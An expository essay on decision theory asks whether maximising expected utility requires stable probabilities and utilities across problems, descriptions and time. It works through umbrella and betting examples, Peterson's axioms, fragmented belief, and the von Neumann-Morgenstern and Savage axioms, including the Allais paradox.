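# Does maximising expected utility require stable probabilities and utilities?

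## The expected-utility rule and four senses of stability

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in philosophy and economics, of how to choose when one is unsure what each option will lead to. Its rule is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest sum. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the rule to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game, in which Pascal valued each player's position at its average payout in money. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer later replaced money with "utility", arguing that an extra coin brings less satisfaction the more coins one has. Bernoulli proposed the logarithm of total wealth as the utility function for everyone.

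Pascal had little reason to ask whether probabilities and values stay the same from one decision to the next, because he took the probabilities from the game and the values from the coins. Modern theorists take both from the person who chooses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to work out someone's utilities from preferences among gambles with known probabilities. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972, first published in 1954) derived the probabilities from preferences as well. On the view of probability he adopted, two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in how confident they are that it will rain tomorrow. This raises the question of whether one person's probabilities and utilities may also differ between decisions.

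### One decision problem in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The numbers in brackets are utilities.

| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (5) | dry but encumbered (5) | 5 |
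| Leave the umbrella | wet (0) | dry and free (10) | 4 |

The rows are *acts*, the options open to the walker. The columns are *states*, the ways the world may turn out that the walker cannot control. Each cell holds an *outcome*, what the walker ends up with if they choose that act and that state occurs. Acts, states and outcomes together form a *decision problem*. The probabilities are the walker's *credences*, or degrees of belief, and the *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether credences and utilities are real states of mind (mentalism) or only a way of describing what someone prefers (constructivism), but the arithmetic is the same either way.

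Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

Savage treated an act as a function: feed in a state, and out comes an outcome. If *f* is the act and *s* a state, then *f*(*s*) is the outcome of *f* in *s*, and the general formula is

$$EU(f) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Here *p* gives the credence in each state and *u* the utility of each outcome. The formula assumes that the chosen act does not affect the probability of the states, which is reasonable for the walker because carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaced *p*(*s*) with the probability of the state given the act. For problems like the walker's, his version and Savage's agree.

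*u* depends only on the outcome, so "dry but encumbered" gets 5 both times it appears in the table. If a walker minds the umbrella more on a fine day because it looks silly, the label covers two different outcomes, and the walker should list them separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same correction in an example about packing for an outing. A bathing suit is worth more at the beach than at the tennis courts, so "I have a bathing suit" is too coarse to count as an outcome, but "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" is specific enough.

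### What counts as the same utility

The choice depends on more than the order of the utilities 0, 5 and 10. Suppose the walker's utilities were instead 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Maximising expected utility now means leaving the umbrella instead of taking it.

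The difference comes from the distances between the outcomes' utilities. With the original numbers, being encumbered lies halfway between being wet and being free, so the walker should take the umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds one half. With the new numbers, it lies only a third of the way from wet to free, so the probability must exceed two thirds. If the probability of rain is 0.6, the first walker should take the umbrella and the second should leave it behind.

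One can find such distances by asking people about gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and von Neumann and Morgenstern took up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is therefore three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, and each number in the second set is four times its counterpart in the first, plus one.

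This works in general. Take any utility function *u*, multiply it by a positive number *a* and add a number *b*. Because the probabilities of the states add up to 1, the expected utility of every act changes in the same way:

$$\sum_{s} p(s)\,[a\,u(f(s)) + b] = a\,EU(f) + b$$

A positive affine transformation changes the zero point and unit of a utility function, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but doesn't change which act has the higher expected utility. Buchak therefore denies that the zero point is a "real" fact about anyone's utilities. The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that all the admissible utility functions have the same ratios of differences between utilities.

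Two utility functions therefore count as the same if they differ only in zero point and unit. Suppose a walker's utilities for being wet, encumbered and free are 0, 5 and 10 on Monday and 3, 13 and 23 on Tuesday. The walker's utility function has not changed, because Tuesday's numbers are Monday's doubled, plus 3. A walker whose utilities go from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8 has changed, and will act differently at some probabilities of rain. Credences cannot be rescaled in this way, because certainty is always 1 and impossibility always 0, so a move from 0.6 to 0.5 is a change of opinion.

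### Four things that "stable" may mean

The first kind of stability holds *within one problem*: the same numbers serve for every option. Without it the sums would not be comparable. Suppose the walker scores "take" with the original utilities and "leave" with those utilities doubled, plus 3. Either scale is harmless if it applies to the whole table. But now "take" scores 5 and "leave" scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 23 = 11, and the umbrella stays at home for no reason except that the walker switched units between the rows. A switch of credences does similar damage. At a 0.3 probability of rain, leaving the umbrella scores 7, but that 7 is no argument for leaving it if the walker's credence is 0.6. The formula excludes both mistakes, since a single *p* and a single *u* serve for every act it compares. (In Jeffrey's version the probability of a state may differ from row to row, but all these probabilities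 come out of one underlying credence function.)

Suppose the same walker must also decide, before setting out, whether to hang the washing in the garden or indoors. Hanging it in the garden is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and hanging it indoors is worth 5 either way. The garden's expected utility is 4 if the walker's credence in rain is 0.6, so indoors is better, and 8 if the credence is 0.2, so the garden is better. A walker who uses 0.6 for the umbrella and 0.2 for the washing will take the umbrella and leave the washing outside, and will have maximised expected utility in each table. This looks odd because both decisions depend on the same weather. But the walker has applied the formula correctly both times, and nothing in it links the *p* in one table to the *p* in the other, so stability *across problems faced at one time* has to come from something other than the formula.

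Utilities can also shift between problems, though the shift is harder to detect. If two problems share only two outcomes, and the agent prefers the same one in both, the utilities of those outcomes can differ only in zero point and unit. Any further difference can show up only if the problems share a third outcome. For example, an agent might assign wet, encumbered and free utilities of 0, 5 and 10 in a decision about the walk to work, but 2, 4 and 8 in a decision made at the same moment about the walk home.

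We can also ask for stability *across descriptions of a single problem*. Savage imagined someone who cares about the only brown egg in a dozen. That person can describe just the brown egg, with two states, rotten and good, or the whole dozen, with 2¹² = 4,096 states, one for every combination of rotten and good eggs. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state in the small description and a set of 2,048 states in the large one. (Decision theorists call a set of states an *event*.) Credences are stable across the two descriptions if the probability of the single state equals the sum of the probabilities of the 2,048.

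The walker could fail this test. Suppose that, after putting rain at 0.6, the walker redraws the table with separate columns for drizzle and downpour and judges each separately, at 0.25 and 0.2. That leaves 0.55 for no rain. If getting wet still counts as 0 either way, leaving the umbrella now scores 5.5 and wins. Splitting the column has changed the choice, although the walker has learned nothing about the weather. Yet the probabilities in each table add up to 1, and the walker has applied the formula correctly to both.

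Redrawing the table is an ordinary exercise, because every table people use leaves things out. Thoma's opening example is the choice between spending a year on a boat in the Caribbean and staying at home. The boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not. Life aboard is worth 200 if it is and 20 if it is not, and life at home is worth 100, so the boat has the higher expected utility, 110 to 100. She then calls her own table "hopelessly underspecified" because it has no column for whether the money will last the year, which matters a great deal.

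The fourth sense is stability *over time*. No symbol in the formula stands for a date. Savage remarked that his theory "makes no formal reference to time". The description of an event may include a date, as in Lincoln's assassination in 1865, but the event so described simply obtains or does not. A walker whose credence in afternoon rain is 0.6 at breakfast and 0.2 at noon can therefore follow the rule at both times. Such a change is often desirable, for example when the clouds have cleared. A sensible requirement of stability over time must therefore be something like the requirement that later credences follow from earlier ones together with what the agent has learned in between. It is less clear what the corresponding requirement for utilities would be, since evidence does not bear on a taste for walking unencumbered in the way it bears on a forecast.

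The formula by itself therefore secures only one of the four kinds of stability, stability within one problem. Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires the other three. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that the core requirements of decision theory have an instrumental justification only for agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable both over time and across different contexts of choice. On her view, stability is more a motive for accepting the theory than a consequence of it.

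### Rankings, representation theorems and sure losses

So far we have started with probabilities and utilities and used them to evaluate choices. Much of modern decision theory starts instead with a *preference ranking*, an ordering of acts or gambles by how choiceworthy the agent finds them. A *representation theorem* is a proof that, if such a ranking obeys certain axioms, one can describe it as maximising expected utility, meaning that some credence function and some utility function exist such that the agent ranks *f* at least as high as *g* exactly when *EU*(*f*) is at least as great as *EU*(*g*).

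"Maximise expected utility" thus has two meanings, which Buchak separates. The narrow one is "Given your utility function, maximize its expectation". The wide one is "Be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". The difference matters for stability because the narrow reading requires us to know which probabilities and utilities the agent has at the time of choice, and whether they must be the same as last time, while the wide reading requires us to know how many choices a single utility function must fit. A ranking of the two umbrella acts constrains that function very little, but a ranking of every act the walker could ever consider constrains it a great deal.

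Many arguments for steadier probabilities and utilities appeal to the money an agent could otherwise lose. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The walker with two credences in rain is vulnerable to one. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains, and that utility is linear in money for such small sums. While thinking about the umbrella, the walker has a credence of 0.6 and will buy the ticket for 59 cents. While thinking about the washing, the walker has a credence of 0.2 and will sell an identical ticket for 21 cents. The tickets' payoffs cancel out, so the walker loses 38 cents whether or not it rains.

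A *money pump* does the same with trades. The agent finds each trade acceptable, but the series leaves it with what it had at the start, minus some money. In the usual example, the agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, it swaps A for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a little to get A back. Buchak reports the view that the real fault is valuing the same thing differently under two descriptions, as a string of separate trades and as a package. If that is right, the fault is there even if nobody exploits it and the agent loses nothing.

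It is open to dispute whether arguments of this kind apply to the walker's decisions about the umbrella and the washing, and how widely the axioms apply. The question here is whether either reading of the rule requires an agent to keep the same credence function and the same utility function across different problems, descriptions and days. The answer may differ among these three cases, and between credences and utilities.

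## The textbook rule: probabilities and utilities as inputs

When used as an instruction, the expected-utility rule turns credences and utilities into a choice, but it doesn't require the agent to use the same numbers in another problem. For example, an agent might be offered a choice between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and at the same moment be offered the same choice with prizes of $50. The agent uses a credence in rain of 0.6 for the larger prizes and 0.4 for the smaller ones. In the table, *v* is how much better $100 is than nothing, and *w* is how much better $50 is than nothing.

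| Prize | Credence in rain | Value of betting on rain | Value of betting on heads | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.6 | 0.6*v* | 0.5*v* | rain |
| $50 | 0.4 | 0.4*w* | 0.5*w* | heads |

Each choice maximises expected utility. The value of money cannot explain the switch, because both bets in a row offer the same prize. If the agent values money, and values it equally in rain and in dry weather, the better bet depends only on whether the credence in rain is above or below one half. Perhaps the agent grows hopeful about the weather when more money depends on it. Most people would call that wishful thinking, but the formula takes the 0.6 as given, whatever led the agent to it.

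This pattern violates Savage's axiom that the size of the prize should not affect which event one would rather bet on. But an agent can carry out the calculation without accepting the axiom. The economics paper *Random Choice and Private Information* explicitly assumes that beliefs are independent of the decision problem, as in Savage's theory and that of Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann.

A familiar defence of maximising expected utility appeals to its long-run results. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Anyone who keeps buying it can expect to gain about 10p per bet in the long run, because the proportion of heads tends towards one half. Similarly, in a series of different decision problems, maximising expected utility each time is likely to maximise total utility if the problems' states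 are independent and the probabilities and utilities are not too extreme.

This does count against the agent with the two bets. If it rains on 55 per cent of such days, each $50 bet on heads returns $2.50 less on average than a bet on rain. If it rains on fewer than half of them, the $100 bets are the bad ones. For utilities, however, the defence assumes the stability in question, because adding the utility gained in one problem to the utility gained in another makes sense only if one scale covers both.

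### Beliefs first or preferences first

The calculation also doesn't specify where the probabilities and utilities come from. The philosopher Martin Peterson distinguishes two approaches, which the LessWrong user lukeprog explains, quoting Peterson, in *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*. On the *ex ante* approach, the agent starts with probabilities and utilities and uses them to work out which acts to prefer. Savage took the *ex post* approach, which derives probabilities and utilities from preferences among risky acts.

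In Peterson's example, a forty-year-old woman wants advice about whether to divorce her husband. An ex post adviser tells her to work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce, and make sure they are consistent. If they are, she may do as she likes, "no matter what her beliefs and desires actually are". An ex ante adviser tells her to put numbers on her beliefs and desires and calculate which option has the higher expected utility.

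Only the ex ante adviser gives her a way to reach an answer she does not have yet, but that adviser asks only about the divorce. Suppose she puts the chance that she would be happy living alone at 0.7 when thinking about the divorce, and at 0.3 when thinking, the same afternoon, about a job that would take her abroad by herself. She could do both calculations without error. The ex post adviser would put both decisions into one large ranking, which might reveal the mismatch. The ex ante approach therefore helps her more with this choice, but it requires less consistency with her other choices.

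In *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Peterson regards the ex post approach's lack of guidance as a serious fault, because someone who can already rank all the risky acts already knows what to do. Supporters can reply that people usually know some of their preferences and have a rough idea of some of their credences and utilities, and that the theory helps them fill in the rest. Peterson answers that they may know too little for this, and that the theory gives them no reason to keep the preferences they began with. One commenter on *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* saw less of a conflict and suggested using both methods, one to check judgements about particular acts against each other and the other to weigh the desires behind them.

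### Peterson's axioms and the objections to them

The ex ante approach has axioms too, but they apply to acts whose probabilities and utilities the agent has already settled. Peterson's textbook version has four:

1. If all the outcomes of an act have utility *u*, the act has utility *u*.
2. If one act has a better outcome than another in every state, and each state is equally probable under both acts, the act with the better outcomes is better.
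3. One can turn any decision problem into a problem with equally probable states without changing the utilities of the acts.
4. For any small loss *t* there is a gain *b* that makes up for it. If one of two equally probable outcomes gets worse by *t* and the other gets better by *b*, the act is worth the same as before, whatever the two outcomes were worth to begin with.

The gain in the fourth axiom must equal the loss. Suppose an act has two equally probable outcomes. Lower the first by *t* and raise the second by *b*, then lower the second by *t* and raise the first by *b*. The fourth axiom implies that the act is still worth what it was at the start. But both outcomes have changed by *b* − *t*, so if *b* and *t* differed, the act would now be better in every state or worse in every state. The second axiom rules out both for an act whose worth hasn't changed.

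The expected-utility formula follows from these axioms. The walker who leaves the umbrella behind has a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0 and a 0.4 chance of one worth 10. By the third axiom, we can split this into five equally probable states worth 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. By the fourth, we can move utility one unit at a time from the tens to the zeros until every state is worth 4. By the first, an act worth 4 in every state is worth 4, which is the expected utility the formula gave.

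The argument depends most on the fourth axiom, which is also the easiest to doubt. If an agent's utilities have an upper limit, an outcome already at that limit can't be improved to make up for a loss elsewhere. Even without a limit, the axiom requires an agent to always accept the same rate of exchange between a good outcome and a bad one. Someone who dislikes a wide spread of outcomes would refuse to make the worst outcome worse in return for an equal improvement to the best. A commenter on lukeprog's post found the axiom circular for a similar reason. Peterson wants to prove how the utilities of several outcomes combine, but the axiom already specifies how changes to them combine.

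It matters more for our question that none of the axioms relates two problems with different prizes. The agent with the two bets can satisfy all four axioms in each problem while using a probability of 0.6 for the $100 bets and 0.4 for the $50 bets. The third axiom does require a little stability between descriptions, since splitting a state must not change the value of any act. But it only covers dividing an existing probability, as when 0.6 becomes three probabilities of 0.2. It doesn't constrain someone who draws up new columns for drizzle and downpour and estimates the probability of each from scratch.

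Another objection to the ex ante approach is that people may have no numerical utilities, or no access to them. Peterson suggests deriving them from an agent's uncertainty about what it will choose. If you think there is a 2/3 chance that you will choose salmon and a 1/3 chance that you will choose tuna, then salmon is worth twice as much to you as tuna. This doesn't work directly for sums of money, because most people are certain they would take $30 over $20. Peterson therefore compares each sum with a photograph of his late cat. He puts the chance that he would take the money at 1/4 for $20, 1/2 for $30 and 3/4 for $40. If the photograph has a utility of 1, the three sums have utilities of 1/3, 1 and 3.

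Wei Dai, commenting on lukeprog's post, pointed out that these numbers imply a 1/4 chance of choosing $20 over $30, although the method began with someone certain to take the $30. Setting the chance of taking the $30 to 0.99 would not help, because $30 would then have to be worth 99 times as much as $20, and the photograph makes it worth only three times as much.

Another commenter replied that the probabilities change as the agent learns. Before working out the utilities, you are unsure what you will choose. Afterwards, you know which option is worth more and are certain to choose it, so you can no longer measure the original probabilities. That would explain a move from 3/4 to certainty, but only if the original guesses are consistent with each other. Someone who expects to be equally likely to choose $30 or the photograph, and gives themselves a 3/4 chance of choosing the photograph over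 $20, must also start with a 3/4 chance of choosing $30 over $20.

Wei Dai's objection is to this way of deriving utilities. It leaves the four axioms untouched, because they apply to utilities from any source.

The ex ante approach doesn't depend on Peterson's axioms either. Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) also starts with probabilities and utilities. Its basic requirement is that an agent should prefer an act that *dominates* another, roughly one that does at least as well whatever happens and sometimes better. The theory gives every verdict that classical expected utility theory gives, and some more where expected utilities are infinite or undefined. Its assumptions are about as strong as the classical ones.

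### Credences as states of the agent

Mentalists object that if a credence in rain is a real state of mind, the agent with the two bets has it before anyone offers a bet, and it does not belong to one table or the other. The rule requires the agent to use its own credences, so it must use the same credence in rain for two problems it faces at the same moment. An agent who enters 0.6 in one table and 0.4 in the other has got its own credence wrong in at least one of them, just as someone who writes different heights on two forms in one afternoon has made a mistake on at least one form.

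This argument relies on only one part of the formula, the instruction to use one's own credences, but it also assumes that the rule is more than a procedure. Thoma distinguishes using expected utility theory to guide one's own choice from using it to judge whether someone chose rationally. When the rule is used as a procedure, the agent can apply it to any numbers. A mentalist judging the choice asks what the agent really believed. If the agent's credence in rain was 0.6 all along, betting on heads for $50 failed to maximise expected utility, even though the agent's own calculation favoured heads.

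*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* offers a derivation of the rule that suits this view. It treats an act as a proposition that the agent can make true, and the utility of an act as how strongly the agent desires to do it. That desire is an average over the states:

$$U(A) = \sum_i U(A \wedge S_i)\,Cr(S_i \mid A)$$

How strongly an agent desires to do *A* depends on how much the agent wants *A* together with each state, weighted by the agent's credence (*Cr*) in that state given *A*. If the act doesn't affect the probabilities of the states, this weighted sum equals the act's expected utility, and the rule is to do what one most desires to do. The functions *U* and *Cr* describe the agent's attitudes to propositions in general, including both bets on rain. Here the credence stays the same from one problem to the next because a single *Cr* covers them all.

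An argument from accuracy also tells against holding two credences in rain. Easwaran presents his own approach as especially useful if probability comes before preference, as it does for philosophers who justify the laws of probability by how close credences come to the truth. One common measure of inaccuracy is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have a total inaccuracy of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if it rains, and the same if it stays dry. An agent who used 0.5 both times would have a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. So by this measure the two different credences are worse than a single one in between, whatever the weather does. (The agent may also lose money by them, but that is a separate argument.)

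Constructivists cannot say that the agent misreported a credence, because on their view there is no credence apart from the agent's preferences. A credence above one half describes the choice between the $100 bets, and a credence below one half describes the choice between the $50 bets, so no single credence describes both. Thoma explains that a constructivist cannot speak of an agent's probabilities when its preferences violate the axioms. Any fault must then lie in the preferences, and whether there is one depends on whether the axioms apply to the two choices together.

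Each view faces a difficulty. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems can neither define credences and utilities nor justify maximising expected utility, which is a problem for anyone who wants to derive both credences and utilities from preferences. Mentalists must explain what it is for someone to have a credence of 0.6. *Realism and representations in decision theory* presses this point using Lyle Zynda's observation that the same preferences also fit credences that violate the laws of probability, if these are combined with utilities by a different rule. Many mentalists would say that a credence is, at least in part, whatever explains how someone acts. But if an agent acts on 0.6 in one problem and on 0.4 in another, it is no longer obvious that the agent has only one credence.

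### Fragmented belief

David Lewis described such a case from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis concluded that his beliefs had been in separate, overlapping fragments, and that he had acted on different fragments in different situations. Once he put them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

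No single probability function could have described the younger Lewis if he had been confident in all three of his beliefs. At least one of them had to be false, so their probabilities could add up to no more than 2. If he had been 90 per cent sure of each, the total would have been 2.7.

Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). He understood beliefs in terms of the actions they dispose people to perform, and allowed that a person may be disposed to act on one set of beliefs in some situations and a different set in others. Each set can be consistent even if the two together are not.

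Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo built this idea into decision theory in *Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience* (2022). They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a particular condition of choice. Elsewhere they give the example that many people cannot think of an English word ending in "mt", yet immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" does. These people have the information available for the second task but not the first. On Elga and Rayo's theory, an agent maximises expected utility using the credences that go with the task at hand. They keep the textbook rule but give up the assumption that the agent has one credence function for every problem.

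This weakens the mentalist argument. Suppose the agent with the two bets noticed this morning that the barometer was falling, but remembers it only when $100 makes the question worth some thought. The agent took the barometer into account in arriving at 0.6 but not in arriving at 0.4. Both are real states of mind, and the agent has reported each correctly.

A mentalist could reply that the agent has one credence, 0.6, and sometimes fails to retrieve it. That reply is natural for "dreamt", since the person plainly knew the word all along. It is harder to apply to Lewis, who had no consistent opinion about the street and the railway to retrieve until he had put his separate beliefs together and revised them. If some people are like Lewis, mentalism alone doesn't justify assigning each agent a single set of credences. We also have to assume that the agent's beliefs are unified, or that they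 ought to be.

On Elga and Rayo's theory, rationality does often require ordinary agents to think in ways that make their minds more unified, although they need not see every consequence of what they believe. This is a demand on the agent's attitudes, in addition to the rule for choosing. It still belongs to decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as being as much a theory of how beliefs, desires and related attitudes cohere as a theory of choice.

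Fragmentation excuses more in some cases than in others. The two questions about "dreamt" provide different cues, whereas both bets depend on whether it will rain tomorrow. An agent who gets the offers separately may have an excuse for the 0.4. But an agent who considers them together and remembers the barometer has the same information for both bets, and fragmentation gives no reason to ignore it.

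## The axiomatic theory: one preference ranking over all acts

Axiomatic theories start from a single preference ranking that covers both bets on rain, along with many options that nobody will ever offer the agent. The textbook rule, by contrast, doesn't require the agent to consider the two bets together. The two best-known theorems in axiomatic theories are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage.

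### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: known probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's ranking covers *lotteries*, options that give each possible outcome a known probability. The domain starts from a finite list of outcomes and contains every lottery over them, as well as every lottery whose prizes are further lotteries. The agent treats these compound lotteries as equal to the simple ones with the same overall chances, so a half chance of a ticket with a half chance of a prize counts as a quarter chance of the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the axioms in roughly this form:

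1. *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
3. *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. *Independence.* If B is at least as good as A, then a chance *p* of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance *p* of A, with C otherwise.

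A ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value gives the same ranking. Any two such functions differ only in their zero point and unit.

We gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75 because the traveller was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. That assumed the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. The axioms replace that assumption. Continuity guarantees that a point of indifference exists, and Independence lets us swap Bangkok for the matching lottery wherever Bangkok appears as a prize. Suppose someone offers the traveller a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. After the swap, this becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller must therefore prefer a 0.4 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to the coin toss.

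So the traveller's judgement in one choice determines another choice with different options. Preferring the coin toss would mean giving Bangkok a utility above 0.8 in the second choice after giving it 0.75 in the first. The formula alone allows this change, but the axioms rule it out if both choices belong to the same ranking.

Continuity is disputed because it implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for an extra $10, which many people deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

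None of this bears on the stability of credences, because a lottery's probabilities are part of its description. If an agent treats one bet on rain as a 0.6 chance of $100 and another bet on rain as a 0.4 chance of $50, these are two different lotteries, and ranking them breaks no axiom. Most real decisions also don't come with given probabilities. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have years of weather statistics, but she still has to judge how far they apply to that day.

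*Role of subjective probability and utility in decision making* reports that theorists concerned with foundations insisted on inferring numerical probabilities from a pattern of decisions rather than assuming them. According to Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from bets before Savage, taking the value of money as given. Savage combined their approach with von Neumann and Morgenstern's and obtained both probabilities and utilities from one preference ranking.

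### Savage's domain: every function from states to outcomes

Savage's ranking covers *all* functions from states to outcomes, whether or not anyone could perform them. The umbrella example has two states and three outcomes (wet, encumbered and free). Each state can be assigned any of the three outcomes, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts, though the walker can perform only two of them.

Three of the nine are *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in both states. One is taking the umbrella, and another makes the walker wet whether or not it rains. Constant acts let Savage rank outcomes as well as acts. Preferring being free to being wet means preferring the constant act that makes the walker free to the one that makes the walker wet. An odder act among the nine leaves the walker dry and free in the rain but wet in fine weather. The philosopher John Broome gave the name *Rectangular Field Assumption*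 to the requirement that the domain include all such combinations.

### Savage's postulates

The first postulate, P1, is that the ranking is complete and transitive. Savage explained a preference between two acts as, roughly, what the person would decide if no other act were available. A ranking of three acts thus summarises three separate two-option choices, which P1 requires to be transitive. P1 also implies that every finite set of acts contains at least one to which the person prefers no other, and Savage took the theory to mean that the person will choose such an act.

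Completeness is a strong demand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in their ranking without breaking the other rules.

Savage intended the postulates mainly as a way to "police my own decisions for consistency", much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs. When he noticed that he preferred *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, he felt uncomfortable, as he would if his beliefs contradicted each other, and found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He admitted that he could not refute someone who would rather follow their own taste than his postulates. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) objected that this normative case for the postulates relies heavily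 on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so evidence about how people choose is relevant to it.

P2, the *sure-thing principle*, is the counterpart of Independence for acts. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect which one the agent prefers. Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against it. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the payoffs in thousands of dollars are as follows.

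| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet I | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Bet II | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Bet III | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Bet IV | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Many people prefer I to II, because I makes them rich for certain, and also prefer IV to III. But I and II differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where III is the same as I and IV is the same as II. By P2, anyone who prefers I to II must prefer III to IV.

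Each preference can maximise expected utility on its own. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and $500,000 has a utility of 1, then a utility of 1.05 for $2,500,000 gives bet I an expected utility of 1 and bet II 0.995. A utility of 2 for $2,500,000 gives bet III an expected utility of 0.11 and bet IV 0.2. But the first preference requires the largest prize to have a utility below 1.1 and the second requires one above 1.1, so no single utility function fits both. Allais's gamblers therefore need different utilities for each choice to maximise expected utility, just as the agent with the two bets needed different credences.

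Pawitan and Lee recount that Savage first chose I and IV, as most people do, then decided he had made an error and changed his preference between III and IV. They ask why he changed that preference and not the one between I and II. P2 doesn't explain this, because it requires only that the two choices match, and an agent can make them match by revising either one.

Under P3, the agent ranks outcomes in the same order whatever event occurs, except for events that make no difference to its preferences. This is reasonable only if the description of an outcome includes everything that matters about it, as "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" did.

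Under P4, the choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the prize. In Pawitan and Lee's example, someone who would rather win $100 if horse B wins a race than if horse A does must make the same choice when the prize is $200. The agent with the two bets breaks this postulate. Since it would rather stake $100 on rain than on heads, P4 requires it to prefer rain for $50 too, provided it would like to win $50.

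P5 requires only that the agent prefer some act to another. Otherwise, there would be no prize the agent wanted to win, and we could not infer their beliefs from their bets. Some philosophers object to defining beliefs by bets because a person who cared about nothing might still think rain more likely than snow.

### From bets to numerical probabilities

Savage used bets to define when an agent finds one event more likely than another. Given any two outcomes, one of which the agent prefers, it finds rain more likely than heads if it would rather have the preferred outcome depend on rain than on heads. P4 makes this definition usable by ruling out cases where changing the prize changes which bet the agent prefers. Otherwise, the agent with the two bets would find rain more likely than heads when tested with $100 and less likely when tested with $50.

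The relation "more likely than" must also behave as probabilities do when events combine, which P2 ensures. Suppose an agent would rather bet on horse A than on horse B in a three-horse race. If both bets are changed to pay out when horse C wins as well, they still have the same outcome whenever C wins, so by P2 the agent must prefer "A or C" to "B or C". The first five postulates are enough for a complete ordering of events with this property, but an ordering alone isn't enough to give rain a probability of 0.6.

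P6 closes that gap by requiring that the states can be divided into very unlikely events. If the agent prefers *g* to *f*, there must be a division into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the outcome of *f* or *g* in any one of them, however much for the better or worse, doesn't reverse or remove the preference. A series of coin tosses shows how such events determine the agent's probabilities. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. Suppose the agent finds all these sequences equally likely, which means that it doesn't care which of them wins it a given prize. Suppose also that it would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 615 of them than on rain. Its probability for rain must then lie between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly 0.5996 and 0.6006. With twenty tosses there are more than a million sequences, and the interval shrinks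 by a factor of 1,024. As the number of tosses grows, the interval narrows to a single probability.

The coin is only an aid to the explanation. As Kopylov (2003) notes, Savage's derivation needs no randomising device from outside the theory. The sequences were equally probable because the agent was indifferent between bets on them, not because we assumed that the coin was fair. That indifference is part of the agent's preference ranking.

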